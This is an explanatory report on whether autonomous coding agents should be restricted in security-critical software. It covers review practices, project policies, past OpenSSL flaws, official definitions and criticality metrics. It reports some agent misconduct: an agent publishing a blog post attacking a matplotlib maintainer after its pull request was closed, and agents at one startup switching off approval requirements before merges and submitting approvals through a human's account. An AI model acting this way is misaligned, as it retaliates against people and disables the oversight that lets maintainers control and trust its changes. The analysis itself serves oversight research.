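# Which software should be off-limits to autonomous coding agents, and who decides?

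## What coding agents do, and what "off-limits" can mean

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task in several steps by itself, reading the codebase, editing files and running tools. Older AI tools completed the line a programmer was typing, whereas an agent takes a request in ordinary language and returns a finished change. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) recount that nearly all the big AI companies released one in the spring of 2025. Developers now use them on all kinds of software, including programs that store passwords, make backups, display web pages and encrypt traffic.

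A mistake in a program of that kind can expose someone's bank login or destroy the only copy of their photographs. Some projects have therefore limited what agents may do to their code, and users are nervous about the subject. The developers of KeePassXC, a free password manager, answered people who thought AI was now writing the program unchecked. Their reply, reproduced in the forum thread *Does anyone else have the same impression?* (2026), was that they had used an agent to draft changes and that a maintainer had reviewed the drafts.

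People disagree about whether such software needs stricter rules than other software, which programs the rules would cover, and who has the standing to set them. Those who want to "keep agents out" also mean different things by it. In *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, Manita and Amari (2026) argue that projects' policies most often go wrong by treating all AI involvement as one category.

### From task to release

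Suppose a user of a password manager reports that a menu on its settings screen cuts off the last option. The project keeps its code on GitHub, a site that hosts software and records changes to it. Someone gives the report to an agent, which searches the code for the settings screen, edits the layout, and runs the project's tests. If a test fails, the agent tries again.

Robbes and colleagues describe a range of supervision, from a developer who approves each action to an agent that picks up a bug report and submits a complete change by itself. Supervision during this work matters even if the resulting code is good, because the agent also acts on the machine where it works. As Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, an agent can run a command that deletes data, or read a file containing secrets, without leaving a trace in the code.

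The next step is the pull request, a proposed change to a project's code that can be reviewed before the project accepts it. A developer may read the agent's work and open the pull request herself, or the agent may open it. *AIDev* (2026), a study of agents' work on GitHub, includes an example in which Copilot, GitHub's own agent, received a task, wrote a patch and opened a pull request with a detailed description. A human reviewer commented, and Copilot revised the patch and replied.

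Code review used to mean that a second person looked at a change, but that person can now be optional. Administrators can let approvals from Copilot's AI reviewer count toward the number a project requires, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The setting is off by default. A few days earlier, GitHub had extended automatic AI review to pull requests written by bots, including its own agent, according to its *Copilot code review* (2026). PyTorch, a library for building AI models, lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from the project's maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

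It is hard to establish how often people still review coding agents' work. Amplifying (2026), which tracks the use of coding agents, checked 268 merged agent pull requests in significant projects and found a human reviewer on 44% of them. People reviewed nearly all the work from Cursor and from Copilot's agent, but less than half of the work from Codex and Devin. The sample is small, so the 44% deserves little weight.

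Merging a pull request means accepting it into the project's code, and a maintainer is a person with the right to merge changes and publish releases. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) counted 9,428 agent pull requests in popular Python projects up to November 2025, of which 7,293 (about 77%) were merged. Merging takes one click or one command, and an agent with a maintainer's login can run the command.

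Last, someone builds and publishes the new version, and many users' machines then install it without prompting the user. At some companies, a change goes live automatically once it enters a particular branch of the code, with no separate decision to release it.

So the tools allow the menu fix to go from the bug report to users' computers without a person reading it. A person takes part only where a project or company has decided that one should.

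### How much of the work agents do

In September 2026, more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's annual report on site activity, published on 28 October. That share amounts to 110 million pull requests. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) adds that the report's totals generally cover both private and public code.

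The true share is probably higher than 40%, because GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, as Rojas (2026) explains in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. But the figure measures first drafts, not lines of code. A person may rewrite a draft heavily before anyone merges it, and many drafts are never merged.

Counting by commits gives a lower number. A commit is a single saved change, and a pull request contains one or more commits. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) attributes 6.7% of commits in the projects it covers to AI in March 2026, up from 1.6% in December 2025, excluding ordinary bots. GitHub's figure for pull requests that month was 17%. The two sets of projects differ, but the gap mainly shows how much the choice of unit matters.

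Neither number describes the software at issue here. The closest available evidence comes from AI World, which looked at critical open-source projects and found that human-authored code declined for two months in a row from March 2026. If that pace held, agents would write more pull requests than people within a year. AI World calls that outcome seemingly unrealistic, and two months is a short period to project from.

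### Assisted and autonomous contributions

An AI-assisted contribution is a change that AI wrote in part or in full, and that a named person reviews, submits and takes responsibility for. An autonomous contribution is a change that an agent prepares and submits before anyone has reviewed it. The distinction depends on human review and responsibility, so a change written entirely by AI can still be AI-assisted.

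In one clear case in February 2026, an agent with the account name crabby-rathbun sent a pull request to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, with no human vouching for it. Manita and Amari recount that a maintainer closed the request under the project's standing ban on autonomous agents. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name.

Most cases are less clear, because reading leaves no record. A developer who scrolls to the bottom and clicks "approve" creates the same record as one who spent an hour on the change. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, measured the effect on his own team's records. He leads engineering on a three-person team at a London financial startup where agents do much of the programming. The team required someone other than the author to approve every change. From 3 to 16 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main code, excluding those from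 dependency bots, formally met this rule. In 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Sometimes the agent was passing on his decision, and sometimes he had left the decision to the agent. Neither he nor GitHub recorded which.

One small startup cannot show how common this is. But a company of any size has the same weakness if an agent works through a person's login, because GitHub records which account was used, not who was using it.

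Developers who review generated code carefully may be less careful about the actions an agent takes, such as running a command. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look.

A person can read code attentively and still miss a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an agent. In some tasks the agent's code was correct, in some it failed visibly, and in some it contained a silent defect, one that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence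 of the defect. People who review security code face silent defects, because a program with a vulnerability usually runs normally.

A project that allows AI-assisted contributions but refuses autonomous ones therefore relies largely on the contributor's word. It can check this by asking the contributor questions during review. LLVM, a project that builds programming tools, does roughly this by requiring contributors to be able to answer questions about their own work.

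### Four things "off-limits" can mean

The strictest meaning is a content ban, under which a project accepts no AI-written code, no matter who has checked it. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, found such bans in 14.9% of the 281 project policies they examined. A content ban is simple to state but hard to enforce against contributors who don't disclose that they used AI, because AI-written code can look the same as code written by a person.

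An accountability rule allows AI-written code but requires a person to answer for each contribution. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that publishes its own software, says contributors to its projects must understand the code they submit. Such a rule can leave a gap if its drafters considered only human contributors. When crabby-rathbun also sent a pull request to SymPy, a Python library for algebra, project members noticed that their policy covered people using AI tools but not an agent acting without a person.

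A merge rule applies later in the process. Agents may write and submit any change, but only a person may merge it or publish a release. KeePassXC says its practice includes this element, with a maintainer reviewing all AI code before it enters the program. This burdens the maintainers, who must read every submission.

Finally, a file rule puts only part of the code off-limits. A password manager's developers might bar agents from changing the encryption code, the code that unlocks the stored passwords and the scripts that build each release. Similarly, GitHub already lets administrators choose which files its AI reviewer may approve.

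The menu fix shows how much these rules differ. The table lists the result of applying each rule on its own in three situations.

| Rule | An agent submits the menu fix and nobody has read it | A developer reads the agent's menu fix and submits it as her own responsibility | A developer does the same with an agent's change to the encryption code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content ban | No | No | No |
| Accountability rule | No | Yes | Yes |
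| Merge rule | Yes, but a person must merge it | Yes, but a person must merge it | Yes, but a person must merge it |
| File rule listing the encryption code | Yes, and an agent may merge it | Yes, and an agent may merge it | No |

Of the four rules, the file rule is the most permissive for the menu fix that nobody has read, yet it bars a change to the encryption code that a careful developer has checked and signed. That makes sense if the worry is where an undetected mistake would do the most damage, but less so if the worry is that nobody is responsible. A project with both worries can combine rules.

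File rules also depend on listing the right files. If the broken menu sets how long the program waits before locking itself, the settings screen is part of the program's security, and a list that covers only the encryption code leaves it out. A fix that begins on the settings screen may well also reach into a listed file. Rojas reports that about 87% of agent-started pull requests on GitHub touch several files, compared with 79% of the others.

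All four rules concern changes to code, so none of them prevents an agent from reading the code and reporting what is wrong with it. For example, Dubost and Mouhartem (2026) disclose in *Temporary AI Policy for CryptPad Development* that the developers of CryptPad, an encrypted office suite, have let no agent write a feature but have used language models to search the code for security problems.

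### Outside contributors and maintainers

CryptPad's statement has separate lists for its core developers and for outside contributors, and the two groups raise different problems. A stranger can use an agent to produce a large change in minutes that takes a maintainer an evening to review. CryptPad drops any contribution that becomes too difficult to review, for instance because it contains a large batch of AI-generated code. Such limits protect reviewers' time as well as the code, and Hora and colleagues found that some other projects restrict new or external contributors specifically.

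Maintainers can merge their own work, so a project's rules about what it accepts from strangers may not apply to them. PyTorch's AI approvals go to its maintainers' pull requests, which suggests that the project extends its trust in those people to the changes they prepare with agents. For a commercial product that only employees work on, only the rules for insiders apply. 1Password, which sells a password manager, has an AI system that reviews its engineers' changes for security flaws. Barker (2026) writes in *Scaling security reviews at 1Password* that about two-thirds of its human reviewers' ratings of the system's findings had been thumbs-down. The company used those ratings to improve the system.

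An insider's agent may also have the insider's access. Manji's agents worked through an account that could change the project's protection settings. In late September and early October, before his team tightened its practice, agents switched the approval requirement off before individual merges and back on afterward. Even if a project writes a merge rule for every contributor, a maintainer's agent may be able to suspend it.

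## What makes software security-critical

Software is security-critical if its defects can expose secrets, destroy data or give an attacker control of a computer. Cryptographic libraries, password managers, browsers and backup tools all qualify, but they fail in different ways. Some of their defects stay hidden for years, and sometimes a fix comes too late to prevent the harm.

### Cryptographic libraries

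A library is code that other programs use so their developers don't have to write it themselves. Cryptographic libraries supply encryption, and OpenSSL is one of the most widely used.

An encryption key is a very large secret number, and it protects nothing if an attacker can guess it. OpenSSL therefore gathers unpredictable data into a pool and generates keys from it. In 2006 a maintainer at Debian, a free operating system based on Linux, was trying to silence warnings from Valgrind, a tool that looks for programming errors. Valgrind had warned that OpenSSL was reading memory before anything had written to it. *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008) recounts that the maintainer traced the warnings to two nearly identical lines and proposed removing both.

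One of the lines was dispensable, but the other added all the unpredictable data to the pool. The maintainer told OpenSSL's mailing list that he didn't know what effect removing them would have, and he received two encouraging replies, one apparently from an OpenSSL developer. Debian removed the lines in September 2006.

From then on, the only thing that varied was the process ID, the number the operating system gives each running program. It had 32,767 possible values, so an affected computer could generate only 32,767 different keys of a given type and size. The total was 98,301 across three processor families, which each produced a different set, according to Debian's guide for affected users. An attacker could generate all of these keys in advance and try each one.

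The keys looked and worked normally, and the flaw lasted almost two years. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) describes running into it nearly a year before Debian announced it, but not reporting it. Luciano Bello, who did report it, had noticed duplicates when he needed a lot of prime numbers, according to a comment under Cox's post.

Debian announced the flaw on 13 May 2008 and released a corrected version. Installing that version didn't change the keys already in use, so every owner of a weak key had to find and replace it. *When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) reports daily scans of more than 50,000 web servers, which found 751 with vulnerable certificates. Of the servers that were vulnerable four days after the announcement, 30% were still vulnerable almost six months later. *16 years of CVE-2008-0166* (Böck, 2024) describes a check of 355,055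 keys that organizations use to sign email, 855 of which still came from the faulty version. Anyone could have forged signed email from the affected domains, which included 1password.com.

The other famous OpenSSL failure, Heartbleed, became public on 7 April 2014. It was an error in a minor feature that lets two computers check that their encrypted connection still works. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one byte, claim it was about 64,000 bytes long, and receive that byte plus whatever lay next to it in the server's memory. By repeating the request, the attacker could collect users' passwords and the private key the server uses to prove its identity.

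OpenSSL releases had contained this error since March 2012. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, estimates that 24–55% of popular sites with encrypted connections were vulnerable. Attacks left no trace in server logs, according to *The Heartbleed Bug*, a notice from Codenomicon, a Finnish company whose engineers were among those who discovered the error.

OpenSSL's developers fixed the error with a few lines of code, but each site then had to install the new version, create a new key and revoke its old certificate (the document that confirms that the key belongs to the site). Even then, an attacker who had stolen the old key and recorded earlier traffic could decrypt that traffic, unless it was protected by forward secrecy, a then-rare method that gives each connection its own temporary key.

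Nearly all the biggest sites installed the fix within a day. But of the sites that were still vulnerable after 48 hours, only 10% replaced their certificates in the following month, and 14% of those kept the old private key, which made the replacement pointless.

Nobody knows how much attackers took using Heartbleed. In traffic recorded at four sites, Durumeric and colleagues found no sign of attacks before the bug was announced. Afterward, they found attempts from almost 700 sources, the earliest within a day. Wheeler's *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (2014) describes one serious break-in at Community Health Systems, an American hospital company, which began with Heartbleed and exposed information on an estimated 4.5 million patients.

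### Password managers

A password manager keeps a user's logins in an encrypted file, the vault, and opens it with a master password. Users complain at once if the program fails to open the vault, but they have no way of noticing if it encrypts the vault badly or suggests weak passwords.

The Debian flaw caused both problems in pwsafe, a password manager that relied on OpenSSL. According to Debian's guide, the passwords pwsafe had suggested were guessable, so users had to change them everywhere they had used them. The guide also describes a possible attack on the vaults, though its writers had not confirmed every detail.

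In the 2022 break-in at LastPass, thieves took backups of around 30 million password vaults, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Trace $35m in Stolen Crypto to LastPass Breach*. They could then guess master passwords on their own machines for as long as they liked. Customers who chose a stronger master password afterward protected only the new copy of their vault. A coding defect that exposed vaults would have much the same consequences for users.

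The Hacker News (2025) reports that some vaults held the keys to cryptocurrency accounts. TRM Labs, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, linked waves of theft over the following years to the stolen vaults. Customers could change a bank password before a thief guessed their master password, but they could not recover coins that a thief had already moved.

Many vulnerabilities in password managers are less serious. Researchers at ETH Zurich devised 25 attacks on Bitwarden, LastPass and Dashlane, but the attacks require complete control of the company's servers. According to heise online's *Vulnerabilities in Cloud-Based Password Managers*, one of the companies therefore rated the risk as medium to low, and the companies had apparently already fixed many of the flaws.

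### Browsers

A browser processes text, images and programs from strangers. A defect in that processing can let a web page read data from other sites or run an attacker's code on the user's computer. Ordinary pages don't trigger such a defect, so it may show no symptoms until someone builds a page to exploit it.

In September 2023 Google fixed a flaw in Chrome and said an exploit for it already existed. The flaw was in libwebp, a library that compresses and displays images in the WebP format. A malicious image could make the library write outside its area of memory, which is a common first step in taking over a program. Firefox used the same library and needed the same fix.

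Browsers usually update themselves, so a fix reaches most users faster than the OpenSSL fixes reached servers. The update fixes the flaw, but it doesn't undo the theft of a password and may not remove what the attacker installed.

### Backup tools

A backup tool can fail every night without anyone noticing, because people rarely look at a backup until they need it. On 31 January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts code, deleted data from its main database by mistake. By GitLab's own account, the staff discovered that they had no recent regular backups of the database. The backup program was an older version than the database and had been stopping with an error, and the warning emails never arrived. The staff restored a copy about six hours old, which an engineer had happened to make for another purpose, and lost the comments and accounts that users had created since that copy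 was made.

GitLab's problem was a mismatch between two versions, but a coding error that produced incomplete files would have the same effect, and no later fix can recover data the tool never saved.

Backups can also leak, since people keep them away from the original computer. Debian warned people who used encfs, a program that encrypts folders, that anyone with a copy of their encrypted files might eventually be able to read them. Users could encrypt their data again with a sound key, but any copies someone else already had would remain weakly encrypted.

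### Why ordinary tests pass

Developers mostly test whether a program does the right thing with correct input. For the code containing the Heartbleed bug, such a test sends a message with its true length and checks that the same message comes back. The code passed this test. Wheeler adds that measuring how much of the code the tests run would not have helped either. Heartbleed was a missing check, and tests can run every existing line without revealing that one is missing.

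A test for the error is easy to write once someone has thought of it. The code archive of FreeBSD, another free operating system, includes a test that sends a message with a false length and passes if nothing comes back. A vulnerable version of OpenSSL sends back 1,024 bytes.

Programs that check source code for known kinds of mistake also did poorly. Wheeler reviewed the leading commercial ones and found none whose normal configuration would have caught Heartbleed, although a little-used free tool called CQual++ did. The error stayed in released software for two years before a Google engineer found it while reviewing the source code and Codenomicon found it separately with a tool that sends malformed input.

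The Debian flaw is harder to test for. Cox could not think of a plausible test that would have found it, because the numbers from any single run looked perfectly random, even though another computer could produce the same ones. If process IDs were spread evenly, a tester comparing about 215 keys from separate computers with the same type of processor would have had a better-than-even chance of finding a duplicate. But few projects would think to collect keys from hundreds of computers to check a change meant to silence a warning.

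OpenSSL's developers had added the process ID as an extra source of variety, and this precaution made the flaw harder to notice. Cox points out that without it every run would have produced identical output, and someone would probably have caught the problem much sooner. Schneier on Security's *Random Number Bug in Debian Linux* (2008) concludes more generally that flaws in random number generators are easy to create by accident and hard to discover.

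### Safety-critical and popular software

Software is safety-critical if its failure can injure or kill people, as with the program that controls a car's brakes. Some safety-critical software is also security-critical, such as the software in an insulin pump that accepts commands by radio. But safety and security require different approaches to rare errors. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible inputs, as Wheeler notes, far too many to test. If it gives a wrong answer for just one of them, a driver whose car runs the program will almost certainly never encounter the error, but an attacker who knows about it can send that input on purpose.

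Popularity alone doesn't make software security-critical. The chart library matplotlib has many users, but a mistake in it usually means a wrong chart. Its popularity matters more if someone adds malicious code, because that code would run on all those users' computers with access to their files.

### Two official definitions

In Executive Order 14028 of 12 May 2021, President Biden directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to define "critical software". He directed CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, to list the software that meets the definition among what federal agencies use or are buying, as NIST's *Critical Software* explains. NIST published its definition that June. Software is critical if it has, or directly depends on, a component with at least one of these attributes:

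- It runs with elevated privileges or manages privileges.
- It has direct or privileged access to networks or computing resources.
- It controls access to data or to industrial equipment.
- It performs a function critical to trust.
- It operates outside normal trust boundaries with privileged access.

NIST's definition covers a lot of software. A writer for Sonatype, a company that sells tools for managing software components, asked whether any software would fall outside it. NIST narrowed the scope in practice by naming 11 categories for agencies to start with and suggesting that they first address software installed on their own machines. The definition remains on NIST's site, but it is a guide for federal agencies and does not bind volunteer projects.

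The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sorts products by function instead. Annex III lists "important" products in two classes. Class I has 19 entries, including operating systems and VPNs, which encrypt a user's internet connection. Class II has four, including firewalls. Annex IV lists "critical" products, all of them hardware, such as smartcards, so the EU's use of "critical" differs considerably from the US government's.

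Neither government's list includes all four kinds of software:

| Software | NIST's starting categories | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | No category of its own, though it arguably performs a function critical to trust | No entry |
| Password manager | No category of its own; the closest is identity, credential and access management | Important, Class I |
| Browser | Web browsers | Important, Class I |
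| Backup tool | Backup, recovery and remote storage | No entry |

Only browsers appear explicitly on both lists. Neither list explicitly includes cryptographic libraries, although Heartbleed and the Debian flaw were in a cryptographic library. Asking what a defect could do is therefore a better way to identify security-critical software than relying on a list of product types.

The Act has been in force since December 2024, and most of its duties are set to start in December 2027. The European Commission (2025) has since issued technical descriptions of the listed categories. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, "password managers" includes programs that store passwords locally and products for companies. But the Act generally leaves out free software that its developers don't make money from, so such a password manager can match an entry in Annex III without falling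 under the law.

### Hard cases

Both definitions apply to whole products, so they are hard to apply to individual changes. According to the law firm CMS, a product's class under the Act depends on its core functionality, regardless of extra features. A password manager's settings screen is therefore part of an important product, whether it controls the color scheme or how long the vault stays open. NIST's definition has the same effect, because one qualifying component makes the whole program critical. A project that wants to treat the two settings differently has to set its own rule.

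Users never run a program's test suite, the collection of tests that developers run on it, and NIST excludes software that agencies use only for testing from its definition of critical software. But if an agent deletes the heartbeat test because it fails, the program is no worse at first, yet the next person to reintroduce the error gets no warning. It makes sense to guard tests of security behavior as closely as the code they check.

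A compiler translates the source code that people read into the program that computers run. The Act's annexes don't list compilers, and NIST left development tools for a later phase, but a compiler can undo careful security work. Many compilers speed programs up by removing instructions that don't affect the result, and this can remove an instruction that wipes a key from memory after use. The source code would still look correct to a reviewer. A defect in a compiler can also affect every program built with that compiler.

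Whether a small compression library is security-critical depends on where other developers use it. Its function looks harmless because it needs no special privileges and keeps no secrets, and under the Act it would fall into the default category with most other products. NIST's definition makes a program critical if it depends on a critical component, but it does not make a component critical because a critical program depends on it. One such library, libwebp, gave attackers a way into browsers because browsers used it to decode images from strangers. This is why some people measure a project's dependents, the programs that rely on it, instead of classifying its function.

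### The argument for exclusion

The case for keeping agents out of security-critical software depends on four premises:

1. Defects in this software do grave harm that is hard to reverse.
2. Agents' changes contain more defects than people's changes, or less visible ones.
3. Review will not catch those defects.
4. Exclusion prevents more harm than it causes.

There is strong evidence that publishing a fix quickly is not much of a safeguard for code that handles secrets, processes an attacker's input or writes someone's only backup. Sixteen years after Debian fixed a bug that generated guessable keys, organizations were still using such keys. Sites that fixed Heartbleed could not take back the data their servers had already leaked.

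The premise is weaker when applied to whole products. Famous failures are the worst ones, and even OpenSSL's vulnerabilities were usually less severe. Durumeric and colleagues count eight OpenSSL flaws in the 13 years to 2014 that leaked information, two of which exposed private keys, and six that let attackers run their own code. Many changes to these products, such as a translated menu or a new icon, have little chance of causing anything comparable. The potential harm is a good reason to restrict changes to particular code, but not every change to a password manager.

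Whether software is security-critical also doesn't depend on who writes the code. People made both of the OpenSSL mistakes, years before coding agents existed, and the Debian maintainer had asked the experts first. Serious potential harm justifies extra care with anyone's changes to such code. To single out agents, a project also needs evidence that their changes are more dangerous than a person's or harder to check.

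## Measuring how much other software depends on a project

Libraries like libwebp matter because of the programs that use them, so finding them requires measuring how much other software depends on them. The best-known attempt is the Criticality Score from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. It rates projects on GitHub from 0 (least critical) to 1 (most critical). If the score were reliable, it would allow a simple rule, such as supervising coding agents more closely in any project that scores above 0.7.

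### How the Criticality Score works

The score combines ten signals, which are facts about a project such as its age and its number of contributors. Rob Pike, a programmer at Google, devised the formula:

C = (1 / Σα) × Σ ( α × log(1 + S) / log(1 + max(S, T)) )

S is the value of a signal, α is its weight, and T is the threshold at which it gets full credit. The software calculates a fraction for each signal, multiplies it by the weight, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the weights. Because of the logarithms, the first few contributors or commits count for much more than later ones. For example, 30 contributors are 0.6% of the 5,000 threshold but get 40% of the credit.

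*Open Source Project Criticality Score (Beta)*, OpenSSF's guide to version 1, lists the signals below. An issue is a bug report or request on the project's GitHub page.

| Signal | Weight | Threshold | OpenSSF's reason for using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months since the project began | 1 | 120 | An older project is more likely to have many users |
| Months since the last update | −1 | 120 | Others are less likely to rely on an unmaintained project |
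| Contributors | 2 | 5,000 | Involvement of different people indicates importance |
| Organizations the contributors belong to | 1 | 10 | Indicates that several organizations depend on the project |
| Commits per week, over the last year | 1 | 1,000 | Slight indication of importance, and more chances for vulnerabilities |
| Releases in the last year | 0.5 | 26 | Frequent releases indicate that users depend on the project |
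| Issues closed in the last 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | Indicates that contributors are involved |
| Issues updated in the last 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | Indicates that contributors are involved |
| Comments per issue, over the last 90 days | 1 | 15 | Indicates user activity and dependence |
| Mentions in commit messages | 2 | 500,000 | Indicates that other projects use this one |

Only the last signal is meant to count dependents, and it does so indirectly, by counting how often GitHub commit messages mention the project. OpenSSF admits that this is "hack-ish" but chose it because it works for every programming language, including C and C++, for which it had no dependency data. Pfeiffer points out in *Identifying Critical Projects via PageRank and Truck Factor* that the count is inaccurate for projects with common names, such as "tasks". Version 2 can also collect a count of dependents from deps.dev,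 a database of software packages, but the default score doesn't include it.

OpenSSF's *criticality score*, the guide to version 2, has the same table, but the software no longer matches it. nathannaveen (2023) posted a version 2 settings file that shows the difference, though one unrelated weight had been altered. Version 1 subtracts points for a long gap since the last update, while version 2 adds points for a short one. This change raises the sum of the weights from 8.5 to 10.5.

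The November 2022 sample data in OpenSSF's *Scoring Tool* fit the new method. One project in the sample was five days old, with one contributor and no mentions elsewhere. It scored 0.140, about two-thirds of which came from its recent update. It would have scored 0.055 under the old weights.

### A busy project and a quiet one

OpenSSF's guides use Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, as their example. The next table shows Kubernetes's score, calculated from the values published with version 1, and the score of an invented library that many programs use but that seldom changes. The points are the weight multiplied by the fraction.

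| Signal | Kubernetes | Points | Quiet library | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months since the project began | 79 | 0.914 | Over 120 | 1.000 |
| Months since the last update | 0 | 0.000 | 6 | −0.406 |
| Contributors | 3,664 | 1.927 | 30 | 0.806 |
| Organizations | 5 | 0.747 | 2 | 0.458 |
| Commits per week | 102.7 | 0.672 | 0.5 | 0.059 |
| Releases | 76 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.105 |
| Issues closed | 2,906 | 0.468 | 10 | 0.141 |
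| Issues updated | 5,136 | 0.500 | 15 | 0.163 |
| Comments per issue | 5.7 | 0.686 | 2 | 0.396 |
| Mentions (dependents) | 407,254 | 1.969 | 50,000 | 1.649 |
| Total | | 8.383 | | 4.371 |
| **Score (total ÷ 8.5)** | | **0.986** | | **0.514** |

The score for Kubernetes agrees with OpenSSF's published 0.9862. Kubernetes has about eight times as many dependents as the library, but this accounts for only 8% of the gap between their scores. Differences in contributors account for 28%, differences in commits for 15%, and the library's six months without an update for 10%. If the library's dependents grew tenfold to 500,000, its score would rise only to 0.56.

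Version 2 narrows the gap a little. With the same values, it scores Kubernetes at about 0.89 and the library between 0.51 and 0.55, depending on how the software reverses the update signal. The version 2 guide still lists Kubernetes at 0.99107, which is what the old weights produce.

A mature cryptographic library can easily resemble the quiet library. Its job changes little from year to year, and few people have the expertise to work on it. Its maintainers also have good reason to avoid unnecessary changes, since Debian once made its encryption keys predictable by removing a line from OpenSSL. Infrequent changes and a small number of contributors lower the library's score. In a guest post for OpenSSF, *Understanding and Applying the OpenSSF Criticality Score in Open Source Projects*, Nathan Naveen (2023) wrote that the score "primarily measures activity, not necessarily criticality". He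 considered high-scoring projects definitely critical, but warned that some low-scoring ones are critical too.

### What companies actually use

Another way to find important libraries is to check which ones finished applications contain. The Linux Foundation and a Harvard research laboratory did this in Census II, published in March 2022. They used data that several commercial scanning firms had collected in 2020 from applications in use at companies and public bodies. The scans covered proprietary programs, whose code outsiders can't see.

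The Census and the Criticality Score disagree considerably. Plate (2022), in *Apples and apples?*, calculated scores for 1,342 of the 1,833 packages in the Census. Packages that companies and governments were using averaged only 0.45, and the lowest scored 0.02. Endor Labs' *State of Dependency Management 2023* reports that 75% of the Census packages scored below 0.64, so a rule that applied only to packages above that score would leave them out.

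Plate also found little overlap between the Census and OpenSSF's lists of the 200 highest-scoring projects in each language. This is weaker evidence because the lists differ in length. The JavaScript packages in the Census came from 576 projects, so a list of 200 could not have included most of them.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each method can measure. As Plate notes, the score can count only open-source dependents, so if a thousand banks build a library into their private software, those uses add nothing to its count. Activity also matters. Plate reports in *State of Dependency Management 2022* that half of the most-used Census packages had no release in 2022, and that 30% had had none since before 2018.

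The Census is the better guide to what organizations run, but its scans favor older projects, because applications take years to build and tend to keep the libraries their developers first chose. The Census also covers only the libraries that applications use. Both comparisons predate the third Census, which came out in December 2024.

### PageRank and truck factor

Counting a project's mentions or direct dependents doesn't show how far a defect in it could spread. If a library has only one direct dependent, but half the internet uses that dependent, a defect in the library can reach half the internet.

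PageRank, which Google's founders invented to rank web pages, accounts for such chains. Applied to software, it gives every package a starting value. It then divides most of each package's value among the packages it depends on, and repeats this step until the values settle. A package ranks high if many packages depend on it, or if a few highly ranked ones do.

Pfeiffer ranked the packages in 15 collections this way, including npm (JavaScript), PyPI (Python) and Maven (Java). One high-ranking Maven package, hamcrest-core, had only 1,038 direct dependents, or about 0.5% of the collection. But 32,596 packages depended on it directly or through one other package, and 63,041, about a third of the collection, depended on it through at most two others.

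Pfeiffer added the truck factor, the number of developers a project could lose before it was in danger. His program assigned each file to the person who had added the most lines to it, then counted how many people it took to cover at least half the files. More than half of the 25 packages he lists as most central had a truck factor of one.

Pfeiffer then compared both measures, PageRank and the truck factor, with the Criticality Score for 92 projects. The score had almost no correlation with PageRank (0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement) and a moderate correlation with the truck factor (0.54), so projects with more core developers tended to score higher. Pfeiffer considers projects with fewer core developers more critical, so by his standard those should have scored higher. For example, idna, a Python library for handling domain names, ranked 14th in its collection and depended mainly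 on one developer, but scored only 0.48.

The truck factor is useful for agent rules because it indicates how much review a project can manage. Requiring two people to read every change an agent makes is pointless in a project with only one active developer. But the measure can be out of date. It gave requests, a Python library, a truck factor of one because the original author wrote so much of the code, although a group now maintains it.

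PageRank also has serious gaps, because Pfeiffer's data covered dependencies within each collection but not between them. For example, Python packages run on the Python interpreter, which relies on OpenSSL, but the PyPI data doesn't include this dependency. The method therefore could not identify OpenSSL as critical to several collections at once.

A high rank doesn't mean a defect would be dangerous either. The top packages in the Java, JavaScript and PHP collections were testing tools, and an ordinary mistake in one is unlikely to expose a user's passwords.

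The results also depend on how a researcher builds the network. Pfeiffer ranked JUnit, a testing tool, highest among Maven packages. *Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network* (2025) used a sample of the same collection and ranked versions of a little-known Apache Felix package highest. Anyone who based a rule on PageRank would have to justify these choices to the projects affected.

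### Scorecard rates security practice

OpenSSF's Scorecard is easy to confuse with its Criticality Score, but Scorecard rates how well a project follows good security practice, not how important the project is. An automated program runs a series of checks, gives each a mark from 0 to 10, and combines them into an overall mark. A vital library can therefore score badly if its developers are careless about security.

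OpenSSF (2026), for example, scanned the Criticality Score's own code on 4 April and gave it 5.8 overall. The code got 10 for code review but 0 for maintenance, because the scan found no commits or issue activity in the previous 90 days. It also got 0 for known vulnerabilities, because the scan found 15. OpenSSF has archived the working group that developed the score and assigned the tool to another group, although its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) still mentions calculating the scores.

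Two of Scorecard's checks are directly relevant to agents. One, Code-Review, checks whether someone other than the author reviewed each of roughly the last 30 commits. According to OpenSSF's description of the checks, it deducts 7 points for one unreviewed change by a person and all 10 for more than one. It deducts only 3 points for unreviewed changes by bots, no matter how many there are. If every recent change came from a bot, the check gives no score.

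These deductions make sense for bots that do routine work, such as updating a dependency's version number, but they are much too lenient for coding agents. If agents with bot accounts made 25 of a project's last 30 changes without review, and people made the other five with review, the project would still get 7 out of 10.

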